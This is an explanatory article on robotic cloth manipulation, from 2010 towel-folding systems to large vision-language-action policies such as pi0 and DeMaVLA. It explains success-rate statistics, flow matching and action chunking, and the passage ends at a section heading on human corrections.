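# Deformable object manipulation, data scaling and the timeline to physical autonomy

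## What are deformable objects, and what would it mean for them to yield to scale?

A deformable object, such as a shirt, a cable, a lump of dough, a carrier bag or a kidney, changes shape when a hand or gripper handles it. Zhu, Cherubini and colleagues point out in *Challenges and Outlook in Robotic Manipulation of Deformable Objects* (2021) that every object deforms a little under force, and that engineers treat an object as rigid when the change is negligible. Manipulation means changing the position or state of objects by contact.

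Robots welded car bodies for decades before any robot could fold a towel. According to *Deep learning-based robotic cloth manipulation applications* (2026), a systematic review, the first system that unfolded and folded wrinkled towels dates from 2010, and the early methods were slow. In July 2026 the American company Sunday reported that its home robot had successfully folded clothes in 99.1% of attempts in homes that were new to it. Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026) called this the company's first evidence that "the long tail can be solved with a general, scalable recipe". The long tail consists of situations that are each rare but together common, such as a thin blouse lying inside out on a dark bedsheet. The recipe is mostly a great deal of data. The question here is whether it works as well as Sunday believes, and for how much besides clothes.

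### Why a crumpled T-shirt is hard

Suppose a robot has to fold a T-shirt that is crumpled in a laundry basket. If the shirt were a rigid object like a brick, six numbers would be enough to describe its position and orientation, which engineers together call its pose. A shirt has no such short description, because one patch of it can move while the next stays put. *Robustness without Wrinkles* (2026), a paper on planning for rope and cloth, describes a plain square of cloth, about 38 cm on a side, by the 3D positions of 64 points, which takes 192 numbers. In an eight-by-eight grid, these points are about 5 cm apart, so the description misses smaller wrinkles. The paper also assumes that each row of points runs straight across the cloth, because the estimate would otherwise have been too difficult. A T-shirt is bigger than this square and has two layers, two sleeves and a hole for the head.

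The robot cannot see most of the shirt either. One sleeve lies under the body and the collar is somewhere inside the heap. Roboticists call this self-occlusion, because the object hides parts of itself. A designer can arrange the workspace so that nothing blocks the camera's view of a rigid part, but Zhu and colleagues write that self-occlusion is inevitable with clothes and bed sheets. The researchers with the 38 cm square dealt with it by comparing the visible length of the cloth with its known length, then filling in points behind the visible surface. That works if someone has measured the cloth beforehand, but a robot in a stranger's bedroom has no such measurement.

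When a robot pulls on a sleeve, the cloth moves and changes shape at the same time, whereas a brick would only move. *Unfolding the Literature* (Longhini, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a review of robotic cloth handling, lists the properties that determine the new shape, including stiffness (resistance to bending), elasticity (how far the fabric stretches and springs back), friction and weight. T-shirts are usually made of knitted fabric, which stretches in every direction, while jeans and dress shirts are made of woven fabric, which hardly stretches and keeps its creases. The same pull can therefore give different results on two garments that look much alike to a camera.

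The robot holds the shirt at only one or two points, and gravity, friction and the fabric determine where the rest goes. Engineers call such a system under-actuated, meaning that it has more ways to move than the controller can command. *Dynamic Cloth Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an early study of fast cloth movements, describes the difficulty as learning to move parts of the cloth that the program does not directly control. Contact with a table helps because the flat surface limits how the cloth can move, but that limit disappears when the robot lifts the shirt into the air. Zhu and colleagues argue that robots should plan to make such contact, which most planners try to avoid.

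Little of this arises on a car assembly line, where the parts are stiff and an engineer can build a gripper to fit one exact size of bolt. Wai-keung Fung, a roboticist at Cardiff Metropolitan University, adds in *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (The Conversation, 2026) that a factory can usually make parts arrive in predictable positions, whereas clothes, toys and furniture in a family home move around all the time.

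Researchers differ on what makes deformable objects hard to manipulate, and the answer affects how far more data can help. David Held of Carnegie Mellon University says in Knowable Magazine's *Need laundry folded?* that the main difficulty is the variety of garments and of the shapes each can take when crumpled, rather than the fabric itself. If he is right, the natural remedy is more examples. But some cloth tasks depend on forces that cameras record poorly. Longhini and colleagues make roughly this distinction. Flattening and folding on a table depend mostly on the cloth's shape, and elasticity does not directly affect the outcome. Dressing a person or hanging an apron on a hook, however, depends heavily on how the fabric stretches and drapes. Folding laundry is therefore a favourable case for learning from many recorded examples, and success there may overstate what the same approach can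 do with other cloth tasks.

### The families of deformable objects

Cloth, rope and bags offer no measurable resistance when two points on them are pushed together. In *Data-driven robotic manipulation of cloth-like deformable objects*, Kadi and Terzić define "cloth-like" by this property and group the objects by dimension. Rope, cable and thread are lines, fabrics are sheets, and bags enclose a volume. A line is easier to describe than a sheet, though it can still tangle. To put something in a bag, a robot must find the opening and keep it open.

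Soft solids such as dough, fruit and living tissue make up the remaining family. They have bulk and resist pressure. Dough keeps the dent a finger leaves, while healthy tissue mostly recovers, and in both cases the amount of force matters as much as where the robot applies it. Mistakes are also more serious. McKenna and Oyekan (2026), in *A Perspective on Open Challenges in Deformable Object Manipulation*, note that even a slight inaccuracy in surgery can do harm, whereas a badly folded shirt only needs folding again.

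The families have needed different hardware as well as different programs. Zhu and colleagues found custom grippers nearly everywhere, including flat clips for towels, a gripper that lets a cable slide through it, and a soft hand for organs. Work with deformable objects includes dressing people in elderly care, fitting cable bundles into machines, picking fruit and stitching wounds, so a method that handles only shirts covers a small part of the field.

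### Three versions of the claim

A policy is the program, usually a neural network, that turns what the robot senses into its next movements. In imitation learning, engineers train the policy to reproduce the actions in demonstrations, which are recordings of a person doing the task. The person may wear sensors or steer the robot remotely (teleoperation). Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which engineers build by teaching a model already trained on images and text to output robot actions. Training starts with pretraining on a large, varied dataset, followed by post-training on a smaller one aimed at the task. Scale covers the amount of data, the size of the model and the computation used in training, but in this field it mostly means the hours and variety of handling data.

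Deformable objects would "yield to scale" if success at manipulating them rose as those quantities grew, without a new theory of cloth or new engineering for every job. People who say this has happened may mean any of three things.

In the modest sense, yielding to scale means that a robot can do the task in a familiar setting, with the sort of garments, surfaces and lighting included in its post-training. Roboticists call such tests in-domain. Most academic work has aimed only for this. The 2026 systematic review covers 41 studies of learned folding and unfolding, most of which used small towels or napkins and dealt with a single task.

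A stronger version requires the robot to handle new objects in new places without retraining, which the field calls zero-shot. Tests with objects and places absent from post-training are out-of-domain, and the generalization gap is in-domain success minus out-of-domain success. This gap can be large, and a video of a robot working in its own laboratory won't show it. When Sunday gave a policy its usual post-training but no pretraining, the robot succeeded in 96% of 50 in-domain attempts and 14% of 50 out-of-domain attempts.

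The strongest version of the claim is that the method extends to other deformable tasks with a modest amount of extra data for each, so that cables, bags or dough no longer each need a research project. McKenna and Oyekan count generalization across types of deformable object among the main open challenges, because current methods are so closely tailored to one object and one task. Sunday's 99.1% is evidence about the zero-shot version, for nine types of garment. The company's only evidence about extending to new tasks with little extra data is a list of skills in progress, including fastening zips and turning trousers inside out, which it has not yet tested to the same standard.

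The strongest version matters most for forecasts of physical autonomy, meaning AI systems doing a broad range of physical work in ordinary places without human hands or remote operators. As long as AI systems depend on people to build, carry and repair things, that dependence limits how fast they can change the economy and how far they could act beyond human control. How soon that dependence ends therefore affects how long societies have to prepare.

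### How to read a success rate

A success rate is the share of attempts that meet a stated criterion, and the choice of criterion can change the rate a good deal. McKenna and Oyekan observe that no general definition of "folded" exists. Some researchers score how completely one half of the cloth covers the other. Sunday counts an attempt as a success when the robot has folded and stacked the garment without help, and grades neatness separately on a five-star scale. A shirt with a sleeve sticking out three inches loses a star but still counts as a success.

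Next comes the number of attempts. A robot that truly succeeds nine times in ten will get through 20 attempts without a single failure about 12% of the time, so a perfect score on 20 attempts cannot rule out such a robot. Statisticians express this with a confidence interval, a range of true rates compatible with the result. A common choice for success rates is the Wilson interval. For an observed rate $\hat{p}$ in $n$ attempts its two ends are

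$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $z$ is about 1.96 for 95% confidence. When every attempt succeeds, $\hat{p}$ is 1 and the lower end shrinks to $n/(n+z^2)$. For 20 out of 20 that is 20/23.84, or about 84%. For 10 out of 10 it is 72%. A robot would need about 381 attempts without a failure before the lower end reached 99%.

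Few robotics papers come near that. Abuelsamen's *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) surveyed 113 learning methods for multi-fingered robot hands. Among the 39 papers that gave the number of real attempts behind each reported rate, the most common number was 10 and the median was 15. Small samples also make it harder to compare policies. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit and colleagues, 2024) compared two policies on a pancake task. One succeeded in 15 of 18 attempts (83%) and the other in 11 of 17 (65%), yet the paper estimated an 11% chance that the second policy was better.

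Sunday's test was far larger, with 778 successes in 785 attempts. The company reports this as 99.1% with a standard error of 0.3 points, which gives a narrower band than a 95% interval. The 95% Wilson interval runs from 98.2% to 99.6%. That calculation assumes, but cannot verify, that the attempts are independent and that the homes and garments in the test resemble a customer's.

Failures accumulate over a day's work. At 99% per garment, the chance of folding a basket of 20 without a failure is about 82% (0.99^20), assuming failures are independent. Across the interval for Sunday's result, that chance runs from about 69% to 92%. To fold 95% of baskets without a failure, a robot would need a per-garment rate of about 99.7%. If failures cluster, say because one household owns many slippery blouses, more baskets will have no failures, but the rest will have more failures each. Success rates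 also multiply across stages, so a robot that collected, washed, dried, folded and put away the laundry, with 95% success at each of the five stages, would finish the whole job about 77% of the time. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot systems, that a 90% success rate with retries is not the same as 90% on the first attempt.

A success rate needs several other facts beside it before anyone can compare it with another:

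- Scope, the range of objects, places and starting states in the test. Sunday left out socks, underwear and accessories. The humanoid maker Figure reported 237 successes in 420 attempts, or 56%, for a mixture of household tasks in 30 unfamiliar homes, according to the Chinese outlet 爱范儿 (2026), in *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活*. That does not make Figure's robot the worse folder, since the two companies tested different things.
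- Adaptation cost, meaning the new data, training or set-up that a robot needs before it works in a new place. Sunday states a cost of zero per home.
- Speed. The French company Gobano Robotics reported 99.5% success over an 18-hour shift of folding white towels, at 68% of a human worker's pace, as DeGeurin (2026), in *Robots are finally folding towels*, recounts. At that pace the robot does about 12 hours' worth of one person's folding in the shift, which may suit a laundry that runs around the clock. Sunday's robot took 2 minutes 19 seconds per garment on average, or some 46 minutes for a basket of 20.
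- Human help. Some home robots do chores while a person in a virtual-reality headset controls them. The reporter 周 (2026), in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了*, passes on Sunday's figure that 99.8% of task time in a trial in 20 homes needed no teleoperation. That is a share of time, and it leaves open how many garments the robot folded properly.
- Who measured. Kress-Gazit and colleagues advise researchers to write the success criteria before the test and to have somebody else score the attempts. Sunday fixed its criteria in advance and published the videos, but annotators whom the company had trained did the scoring.

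## How did robots handle cloth before large learned policies?

### Finding the corners of a towel

In 2010 Jeremy Maitin-Shepard and Pieter Abbeel of the University of California, Berkeley, working with two undergraduates, programmed a two-armed robot to fold a pile of towels it had not seen before. Engineers could already make a robot fold a towel that lay flat in a known position. The hard part was getting a towel from a heap into that position, which the Berkeley group did by finding its corners. A robot that holds two neighbouring corners of a towel can stretch it into a rectangle, and gravity straightens most of the rest.

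In *Researchers develop a robot that folds towels*, a university announcement, Ness (2010) describes a robot that picked up a towel with one arm and turned it slowly in front of a pair of cameras, then did the same with the other arm. Its program matched each pixel in one image with the same spot in an image from another angle, built a 3D shape from the matches, and searched it for corners. It used only geometric cues, so colour and pattern made little difference. *A Data-Centric Approach For Dual-Arm Robotic Garment Flattening* (2022) adds that the robot had to drop and regrasp the towel several times before it held two suitable points. The robot then folded the towel on a table, smoothing it after each fold.

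The robot succeeded in all 50 trials, with towels of many sizes, materials and appearances. The Wilson interval for 50 out of 50 has a lower bound of 93%, so this is stronger evidence than the 10 or 15 attempts behind many later results. But each towel took about 20 minutes, according to Michigan Public (2015). Abbeel explained why in *Laundry duty getting you down?* (2011). Matching one pair of images took two or three seconds, and the robot needed so many viewpoints that finding the first corner could take five minutes, after which it had to find a second. The group eventually cut the time to a minute and a half per towel, though the robot could still fail on a bundled-up sock or an inside-out baby's onesie.

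### Planning folds as geometry

While that group worked on the heap, van den Berg, Miller and colleagues (2011), in *Gravity-Based Robotic Cloth Folding*, simplified the fold itself. Their idea was to reason about the geometry of cloth and leave out most of its physics. Suppose a towel lies flat and the robot slowly lifts one edge. If the fabric bends freely and does not stretch, the lifted part hangs straight down from the grippers while the rest stays where it was. The robot raises the edge until the boundary between hanging and lying cloth reaches the line where the fold should be, then carries the edge across and lowers it. Every point on the moving part lands at its mirror image. For a point $p$, a fold line through $a$, and a unit vector $n$ at right angles to that line, the landing point is

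$$p' = p - 2\big((p-a)\cdot n\big)\,n$$

A program can compute this instantly without simulating the fabric. But the fold line is defined relative to the garment's outline. To fold the left sleeve in at the shoulder, for example, the program must already have located the sleeve and shoulder on a flat shirt. When the shirt is crumpled, the visible outline is the heap's, so the formula can't be applied. In *Bringing Clothing into Desired Configurations with Limited Perception*, Cusumano-Towner, Singh and colleagues (2011) write that this line of work reliably folds a wide range of articles, but they place it among methods that start from a spread-out or partly spread-out garment.

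Early folding plans ignored what the robot's arms could reach, so the PR2, the robot that Berkeley used, often could not carry them out. Lakshmanan, Sachdev and colleagues point this out in *A Constraint-Aware Motion Planning Algorithm for Robotic Folding of Clothes*, which presents a planner that takes the robot's limits into account. Real fabric also sags and slides in ways that a plan fixed beforehand cannot correct. In a 2024 comparison reported by Knowable Magazine, a robot had to fold a rectangle of cloth in half and was scored on the overlap between the two halves, with 1 for a perfect fold. A fixed pick-and-place movement scored 0.41, while AdaFold, a program by Alberta Longhini and others that revises its path during the fold, scored 0.83.

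Robots could fold cloth reliably and fairly quickly when its shape was known and their movements had been worked out in simulation beforehand. In *Folding Deformable Objects using Predictive Simulation and Trajectory Optimization* (2015), a two-armed Baxter robot folded three sizes of towel ten times each without a failure, in 83 to 90 seconds. So by the middle of the decade, most of the remaining difficulty was in the steps before the first fold.

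### A classical pipeline, and how one error spoils the rest

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues used a chain of separate programs for that earlier part. Their robot started with a crumpled article of clothing that it had not yet identified.

1. The robot picks up the article with one gripper and lets it hang.
2. The free gripper takes hold of the lowest hanging point, and the first gripper lets go. After two or three rounds, the robot is holding one of only a few places, whatever it picked up at first. With a pair of trousers it ends up alternating between the rims of the two legs.
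3. The robot measures how far the article hangs from one gripper. It then holds the article with both grippers and records the outline against the background.
4. The program compares these measurements with a simulated version of every article it has on file, held at every possible pair of points, and works out which combination is most probable.
5. Treating that combination as correct, the program plans a series of moves in which the robot lays the article on a table and takes hold of it elsewhere, until it holds a T-shirt by the shoulders, say, or trousers by the waist.
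6. The robot lays the article flat, and a geometric planner can take over the folding.

The uncertainty shrinks mainly in the second and fourth steps. The program represents each garment as a mesh of $N$ points. If the robot holds the garment at point $i$, the program estimates the chance that point $j$ hangs lowest as

$$P(j \text{ lowest} \mid i \text{ held}) = \frac{e^{\lambda d_{ij}}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{\lambda d_{ik}}}$$

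where $d_{ij}$ is how far below $i$ the simulation puts $j$, and $\lambda$ expresses how much to trust the simulation. Points that hang low in the simulation get most of the probability, so a few regrasps turn "anywhere on the garment" into a short list. The height then rules out articles of the wrong size, since a garment that hangs 70 cm is very unlikely to be one that should hang 40 cm. The outline separates most of what is left.

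The group tuned this on one set of articles and tested it on seven others. Their system covered the first five steps. Doumanoglou, Stria and colleagues (2016), in *Folding Clothes Autonomously*, later handled the full sequence for a pile of clothes: picking out one garment, recognizing its type, unfolding it in the air, laying it roughly flat and folding it.

An error early in such a chain passes to every later stage. The formula assumes that the gripper caught the cloth, so if it closed on air, the program still updates its probabilities as though the grasp had succeeded, and every later estimate builds on that mistake. A gripper can also catch too much cloth. De Gusseme, Lips and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Dataset and Benchmark for Robotic Cloth Unfolding Grasp Selection* that two points a centimetre apart in a hanging shirt may be far apart along the fabric, so a robot that aims for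 one edge may pinch two layers. The shirt then opens only partway, and its outline may resemble that of another garment. Because the planner accepts the best match without checking it, a program that mistakes a shirt's hem for its shoulders will hold the shirt up by the hem, lay it down the wrong way round and fold along lines meant for the other end, even if each movement is accurate.

### Learning from simulation and from a few hours of practice

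Machine learning could replace some of these hand-built stages. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a score and adjusts itself to score higher. This takes so many attempts that researchers moved the practice into simulation. *SoftGym* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduced ten simulated tasks with rope, cloth and fluid so that different groups could compare their methods. Its simulator represents cloth as a grid of particles joined by springs. It ran a million steps in six hours, while a real robot would have needed at least 35 hours.

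Lin and colleagues scored each method on a scale from 0, for doing nothing, to about 1, for the best performance they thought possible. A planner with access to the position of every particle and to the simulator's own physics solved most of the tasks. Programs that received only camera images scored far lower, especially at straightening a rope and at spreading or folding a cloth. Their scores had levelled off, which suggested that longer training would not help. Giving a learning program the position of every particle did not solve the problem either, because there were too many numbers to learn from. The positions of the four corners were enough for folding a flat cloth but not for spreading a crumpled one. The simulation also made grasping easier than it is in reality, because its gripper was a sphere that the nearest particle stuck to.

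*FlingBot* (Ha and Song, 2021) made progress by giving the program much less to learn. Its two robot arms always made the same movement, much as a person spreads a sheet over a bed. They pinched the cloth at two points, lifted it 30 cm, stretched it taut, flung it forward at 1.4 metres per second, pulled back and laid it down. The program only had to choose the two points. For each candidate pair, it predicted how much the fling would increase coverage (the cloth's visible area divided by its area when flat), and it picked the pair with the highest prediction. It trained for six days on one graphics card using simulated flings of 2,000 rectangular cloths, and then on 257 flings by real robots.

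In simulation, cloths within the robot's reach started at about 29% coverage. Flinging added 63 percentage points on average, compared with 29 for picking up and placing the cloth one point at a time. The program also unfolded simulated T-shirts, although it had trained only on rectangular cloths. On the real robots, coverage passed 80% for a small cloth, a bath towel and a T-shirt, in ten tests of each.

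Those real-world figures exclude every attempt in which a gripper missed the cloth. The grippers grasped the small cloth in 78% of attempts, the T-shirt in 76% and the thick bath towel in only 45%, so the towel's coverage figure describes less than half of the attempts. FlingBot was also limited to unfolding.

Other groups trained robots without simulation. In *Learning Arbitrary-Goal Fabric Folding with One Hour of Real Robot Experience* (2020), a robot practised for an hour and then attempted six folds it had not trained on, working from a picture of the result, but each attempt began with the fabric flat and centred. In *Learning to Fold Real Garments with One Arm* (2022), folds reached only 76% of the target overlap on average even when a person steered the robot, and a program that had learned from two demonstrations did about as well. The movements available to a single arm limited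 the results, and the researchers concluded that better-designed movements would help folding more than better algorithms. More data cannot help a robot that is unable to make the necessary movement, so the later gains from data also depended on two-armed robots with finer control.

*SpeedFolding* (Avigal, Berscheid and colleagues, 2022) combined several of these ideas to take a garment from crumpled to folded. A neural network used an overhead camera image to choose among a fling, a pick-and-place move and a drag, and to set the position and angle of both grippers. It also determined when the garment was smooth enough to fold, because a garment can have high coverage and still have a wrinkle or a tucked corner. To fold the garment, the program needed a user to supply the outline of a flat garment and a list of fold lines. It shifted and scaled the outline to match the camera image, chose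 two points to grip, and mirrored them across each line, as in the geometric method.

All the training data came from one T-shirt. People labelled 600 images in an hour, the robot then practised on its own for 16 hours, and people spent another three hours relabelling some of its attempts, for a total of 4,300 actions. The results, with 15 trials in each row, were:

| Garment and folding method | Success | Folds per hour |
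|---|---|---|
| Training T-shirt, fold lines | 93% | 30.8 |
| Training T-shirt, fling that runs straight into a fold | 93% | 40.9 |
| Training T-shirt, "2-second" fold | 53% | 19.7 |
| New T-shirt, fold lines | 80% | 20.4 |
| New towel, fold lines, after adding 20 towel images | 87% | 52.9 |

Avigal and colleagues reported that earlier systems starting from a crumpled garment managed three to six folds per hour, so by their count this was a large gain in speed. The success rates are uncertain because they come from few trials. The 93% rate is 14 successes in 15 trials, which is compatible with a true rate from 70% to 99%. For the new T-shirt, with 12 successes, the range is 55% to 93%, so the trials are too few to show how much performance dropped on an unfamiliar shirt. Avigal and colleagues also excluded trials that ended early because the motion planner failed, and they assumed a clear,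 flat workspace and a garment that stood out against it.

### The folding machines that failed

Two companies tried to sell laundry-folding machines during these years. The Japanese machine Laundroid cost $16,000, and its maker filed for bankruptcy in 2019. FoldiMate, a Silicon Valley company, attracted attention with a prototype (Michigan Public, 2022) and showed it several times at CES, the annual electronics fair in Las Vegas, but never delivered a machine to a customer. 凤凰网's *数十亿美元机器人公司，为何都盯上了叠衣服？* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on Business Insider, attributes the failures to high cost and poor reliability. This is a journalist's explanation without test results, but it fits the research of the time, when laboratory robots often needed 10 to 20 minutes per garment. In the same report, the roboticist Ayanna Howard argues that people will consider paying a high price only for a robot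 that does enough useful jobs, which a machine that only folds cannot do.

### A common test in Yokohama

Each laboratory had so far tested its own robot on its own cloth, with its own rules about which attempts counted. Other laboratories could not always reproduce the results. When Avigal and colleagues ran the FlingBot program on their equipment, it fell short of the 80% coverage that Ha and Song had reported, apparently because the grippers often missed. In May 2024, at the robotics conference ICRA in Yokohama, De Gusseme and colleagues ran a competition in which eleven teams had to use the same two-armed robot in front of an audience.

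The test evaluated only the choice of where to grasp a hanging garment. The right arm lifted a crumpled garment by its highest point, and the left arm took hold of the lowest point, so that the garment hung from the left gripper. Each team's program then had 30 seconds to choose a grasp point for the right arm. The arms pulled the garment taut, and a camera measured coverage. The test used four T-shirts and four towels, half of them new to the teams, and each team tried every item twice. Missed grasps counted towards the average and could not be retried.

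The winning program, from Chonnam National University in South Korea, used no machine learning and reached an average coverage of 0.60. It drew a rough polygon around the hanging garment and grasped the corner second furthest from the left gripper. If the robot holds a towel by one corner, for example, the lowest point is usually the opposite corner, and stretching the towel between those two produces a long diagonal fold. The corners next to the held one hang higher, so the second-furthest corner is a better guess. Another program without learning came third with 0.55, mainly because it missed the cloth only once in 16 attempts.

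The nine learning programs scored coverage between 0.35 and 0.57. One gripped the cloth in 88% of its attempts but achieved a coverage of only 0.37, because it grasped too deep in the middle and caught several layers. Each team had only 16 attempts and its results varied widely, so the order of the top three could easily have been different. The winner's 0.60 was well below the 0.80 to 0.85 that laboratories had reported for their own systems. De Gusseme and colleagues attribute this gap partly to easier rules in earlier papers, which often allowed several actions or left failed grasps out of their results. They also caution that differences in starting position and choice of garments make a direct comparison difficult.

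This result is not evidence against learning from large amounts of data, because the organizers supplied only about 500 example grasps, while recent training sets contain thousands of hours. The learning team that came second had first trained its program on 6,000 towel images of its own, which suggests that more data helped, though it is only one team. The programs did about as well on new garments (0.47 on average) as on familiar ones (0.49), but most of them struggled equally with both, and the new items were still T-shirts and towels. The format also excluded any method that watches the cloth and corrects itself as it moves. Researchers have continued to use the task, including in *Vision-Based 6-DoF Grasp Pose Estimation for Robot Cloth Unfolding* (2026).

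Robots first achieved high success in 2010, when one folded 50 towels, a single simple shape, at about three an hour. By 2015 the Berkeley group had cut the time to a minute and a half per towel, and in 2022 SpeedFolding folded crumpled T-shirts at 20 to 41 an hour, depending on the shirt and the method. Variety improved much less, and in 2024 most of the field still failed on T-shirts and towels. Sunday's robot folds about 26 garments an hour, slower than SpeedFolding at its best, but it handles nine types of garment in homes where it has never been.

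## How does a large learned policy fold a shirt?

SpeedFolding could fold a crumpled T-shirt only after a user had supplied the outline of a flat shirt and a list of fold lines. DeMaVLA, a policy from the Chinese appliance maker Midea and Tongji University, needs neither. One neural network receives camera images and a short instruction, and it controls two robot arms that take a garment from a basket and fold it on a table. *DeMaVLA* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the policy in enough detail to follow a shirt through most of its parts.

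The design grew out of work on cheap robot arms. In 2023 Tony Zhao and colleagues released ALOHA, a pair of low-cost arms that a person teleoperates, and trained it on precise two-handed tasks with a few hours of demonstrations. ALOHA Unleashed, a follow-up from October 2024, produced policies that could tie shoelaces. In the same month the American company Physical Intelligence applied this kind of training to a VLA. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) trained the model, *π0*, on about 10,000 hours of demonstrations covering seven robot set-ups and 68 tasks. After further training on laundry, the robot took crumpled clothes out of a bin, folded them one after another and stacked them, though the team scored each task over only ten trials. DeMaVLA follows π0's general design, and Midea used π0 as the baseline for comparison.

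### From camera images to arm movements

For each decision, DeMaVLA's network receives images from three cameras, a written instruction and the robot's current joint positions. Similar robots at Physical Intelligence have one camera between the arms and one on each wrist, close to the cloth.

The network has 6.6 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A vision encoder with 0.4 billion parameters turns the images into tokens, lists of numbers that each represent a patch of an image. A language model with 4.0 billion combines these tokens with the words of the instruction. Both parts come from Qwen3-VL, which Alibaba had already trained on images and text, so the policy starts with a link between the word "sleeve" and pictures of sleeves. The other 2.2 billion parameters form the action expert, which takes in the joint positions and produces the movements.

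The output is an action chunk, a list of commands for the next $H$ time steps:

$$A_t = [a_t, a_{t+1}, \dots, a_{t+H-1}]$$

Each $a$ is one command to both arms. In π0 a chunk has 50 commands, and the robot carries out up to 50 commands a second. A robot with two six-jointed arms and two grippers needs 14 numbers per command, so π0 produces 700 numbers for about a second of movement.

Su and colleagues gave DeMaVLA's action expert the same layered structure as its language model, so that each layer of the expert can draw on the matching layer of the language model. A full copy would have been slow because the expert has to run repeatedly. π0, for example, runs its language model once for each chunk but its action expert ten times. Su and colleagues therefore removed every other layer from the expert, which cut its size roughly in half. It is still about seven times larger than π0's expert,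 which has 300 million parameters.

### Turning noise into a movement

People fold shirts in different ways. Suppose half the demonstrators fold the left sleeve first and half fold the right. If engineers train a network to output the movement that is closest on average to all the demonstrations, it will send the gripper halfway between the sleeves, to the chest of the shirt, where no demonstrator went. The policy instead has to learn the range of movements that people make in a situation and then pick one.

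Flow matching does this by training the network to turn random noise into a plausible movement. Yu, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, write out the procedure for π0, and DeMaVLA uses the same approach. Each training step works like this:

1. The training program takes a recorded chunk $A$, together with the observation $o$ (images and joint positions) and the instruction $g$ that went with it.
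2. It draws a chunk of random numbers $\varepsilon$ of the same size.
3. It picks a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and blends the two, so that $A^\alpha = (1-\alpha)A + \alpha\varepsilon$. At $\alpha = 0$ the blend is the real movement, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is pure noise.
4. The network receives the blend, $\alpha$, the observation and the instruction, and predicts the difference between the noise and the real movement.

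Training then adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to make this quantity as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{Hd}\,\big\| v_\theta(A^\alpha, \alpha \mid o, g) - (\varepsilon - A)\big\|^2\right]$$

Here $v_\theta$ is the network's prediction and $\varepsilon - A$ is the true difference, which you can picture as an arrow from the movement to the noise. The formula squares the gap between the predicted and true arrows, averages it over the $H$ steps and the $d$ numbers in each step, and then over all the recorded chunks, noise samples and values of $\alpha$ (the $\mathbb{E}$).

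When the robot is working there is no recorded chunk. The program starts from pure noise and moves a short distance against the predicted arrow, several times over:

$$A \leftarrow A - \delta\, v_\theta(A, \alpha \mid o, g)$$

π0 takes ten steps with $\delta = 0.1$, which brings $\alpha$ from 1 down to 0.

A one-number example shows why the result is one of the demonstrated movements and not their average. Let −1 mean "left sleeve first" and +1 mean "right sleeve first", each in half of the demonstrations. A network that gives one best answer outputs the average, 0. With a perfectly trained flow-matching network and ten steps, a run that starts from a noise value of 0.5 first falls to about 0.35, because at high noise levels the blend contains little information about which sleeve it came from. The value then indicates one option more and more clearly, and the run climbs to 1. A run that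 starts at −0.5 ends at −1. The random starting point therefore determines which sleeve comes first, and each comes first about half the time.

### Planning a second ahead

A robot that takes 50 commands a second leaves 20 milliseconds for each. Running a network of several billion parameters ten times in that window is hard, but the deadline is far looser if the policy produces a second of movement at once, as a chunk. Chunks also keep the movement consistent, since a policy that drew fresh noise for every command might head for the left sleeve at one moment and the right sleeve at the next. Black and colleagues compared π0 with OpenVLA, a larger model that predicts one command at a time, after training both on the same data. π0 did far better on all five test tasks, including folding a T-shirt that started flat. They attribute the gap to OpenVLA's lack of chunks, although the two models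 differ in other ways.

The drawback is that the robot acts on an old picture. If the hem slips from the gripper just after the cameras take their images, the remaining motions in the chunk are still those planned for a gripper holding the hem. Robots therefore usually carry out only the first part of a chunk before the policy plans again from new images.

The robot keeps moving while the policy computes its next chunk of actions. If a new chunk takes 100 milliseconds to compute and the robot carries out 50 commands a second, it will complete five more commands from the old chunk before the new one arrives. *Action-Prior Denoising for Smooth Real-Time Chunking* (2026) explains that with a delay of $d$ steps, the first $d$ actions of the new chunk must still come from the old one. If the new chunk started from a different position, the arm would jerk, which could pull the cloth out of place.

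Real-time chunking deals with this by having the policy plan each new chunk around the commands the robot has already committed to. The first version enforced the match with extra computation while the robot was running, which lengthened the delay it was meant to hide. *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (Black, Ren and colleagues, 2025) moved this work into training. The method simulates a delay by leaving the first few actions of each recorded chunk free of noise and adding noise only to the rest. The objective above then counts errors only in the noisy part, so the network learns to continue smoothly from commands it cannot change. In simulation, this worked better than the earlier version when delays were long. On real robots that built boxes and made espresso, it matched the earlier version's success and speed with less computation.

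Su and colleagues used this method in post-training both DeMaVLA and their π0 baseline. *Action-Prior Denoising for Smooth Real-Time Chunking* refines the method so that the old chunk also influences a stretch of the new one beyond the committed commands.

### Why copying people is not enough

So far the policy has only learned to imitate, and imitation is known to recover poorly from mistakes. Suppose the gripper grasps a sleeve two centimetres too low. The fold comes out crooked, and the hem hangs over the edge of the table. Demonstrators who grasped the sleeve correctly never had to deal with a hanging hem, so the policy has no example of what to do next. Its next movement is partly a guess, which may put the shirt in an even less familiar position.

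A rough calculation shows how much this matters over a long task. Suppose that folding a shirt takes $T$ decisions and that the policy makes an error with probability $e$ at each one. If it recovers at once, the expected number of bad decisions is $eT$. If it never recovers, an error at decision $t$ spoils all the decisions from there to the end, and the expected number is about

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} e\,(T-t+1) \approx \frac{eT^2}{2}$$

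If a policy makes one decision a second for two minutes, with an error rate of one in a thousand, the first figure is 0.12 and the second is about 7. About 11% of attempts would contain at least one error, and a policy that cannot recover would fail on all of them.

Rigid objects suffer from the same problem, but a mishandled shirt can take on far more shapes than anyone could demonstrate.

Pretraining helps to some extent. Black and colleagues argue in the π0 paper that a large and varied dataset contains many clumsy moments and recoveries, whereas carefully chosen demonstrations contain few. They say that training only on the polished data gives a brittle policy, and that pretraining alone gives one that isn't fluent. But the mistakes in the pretraining data were made by people steering many different robots, so a folding policy also needs examples of recovering from its own mistakes.

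### Human corrections

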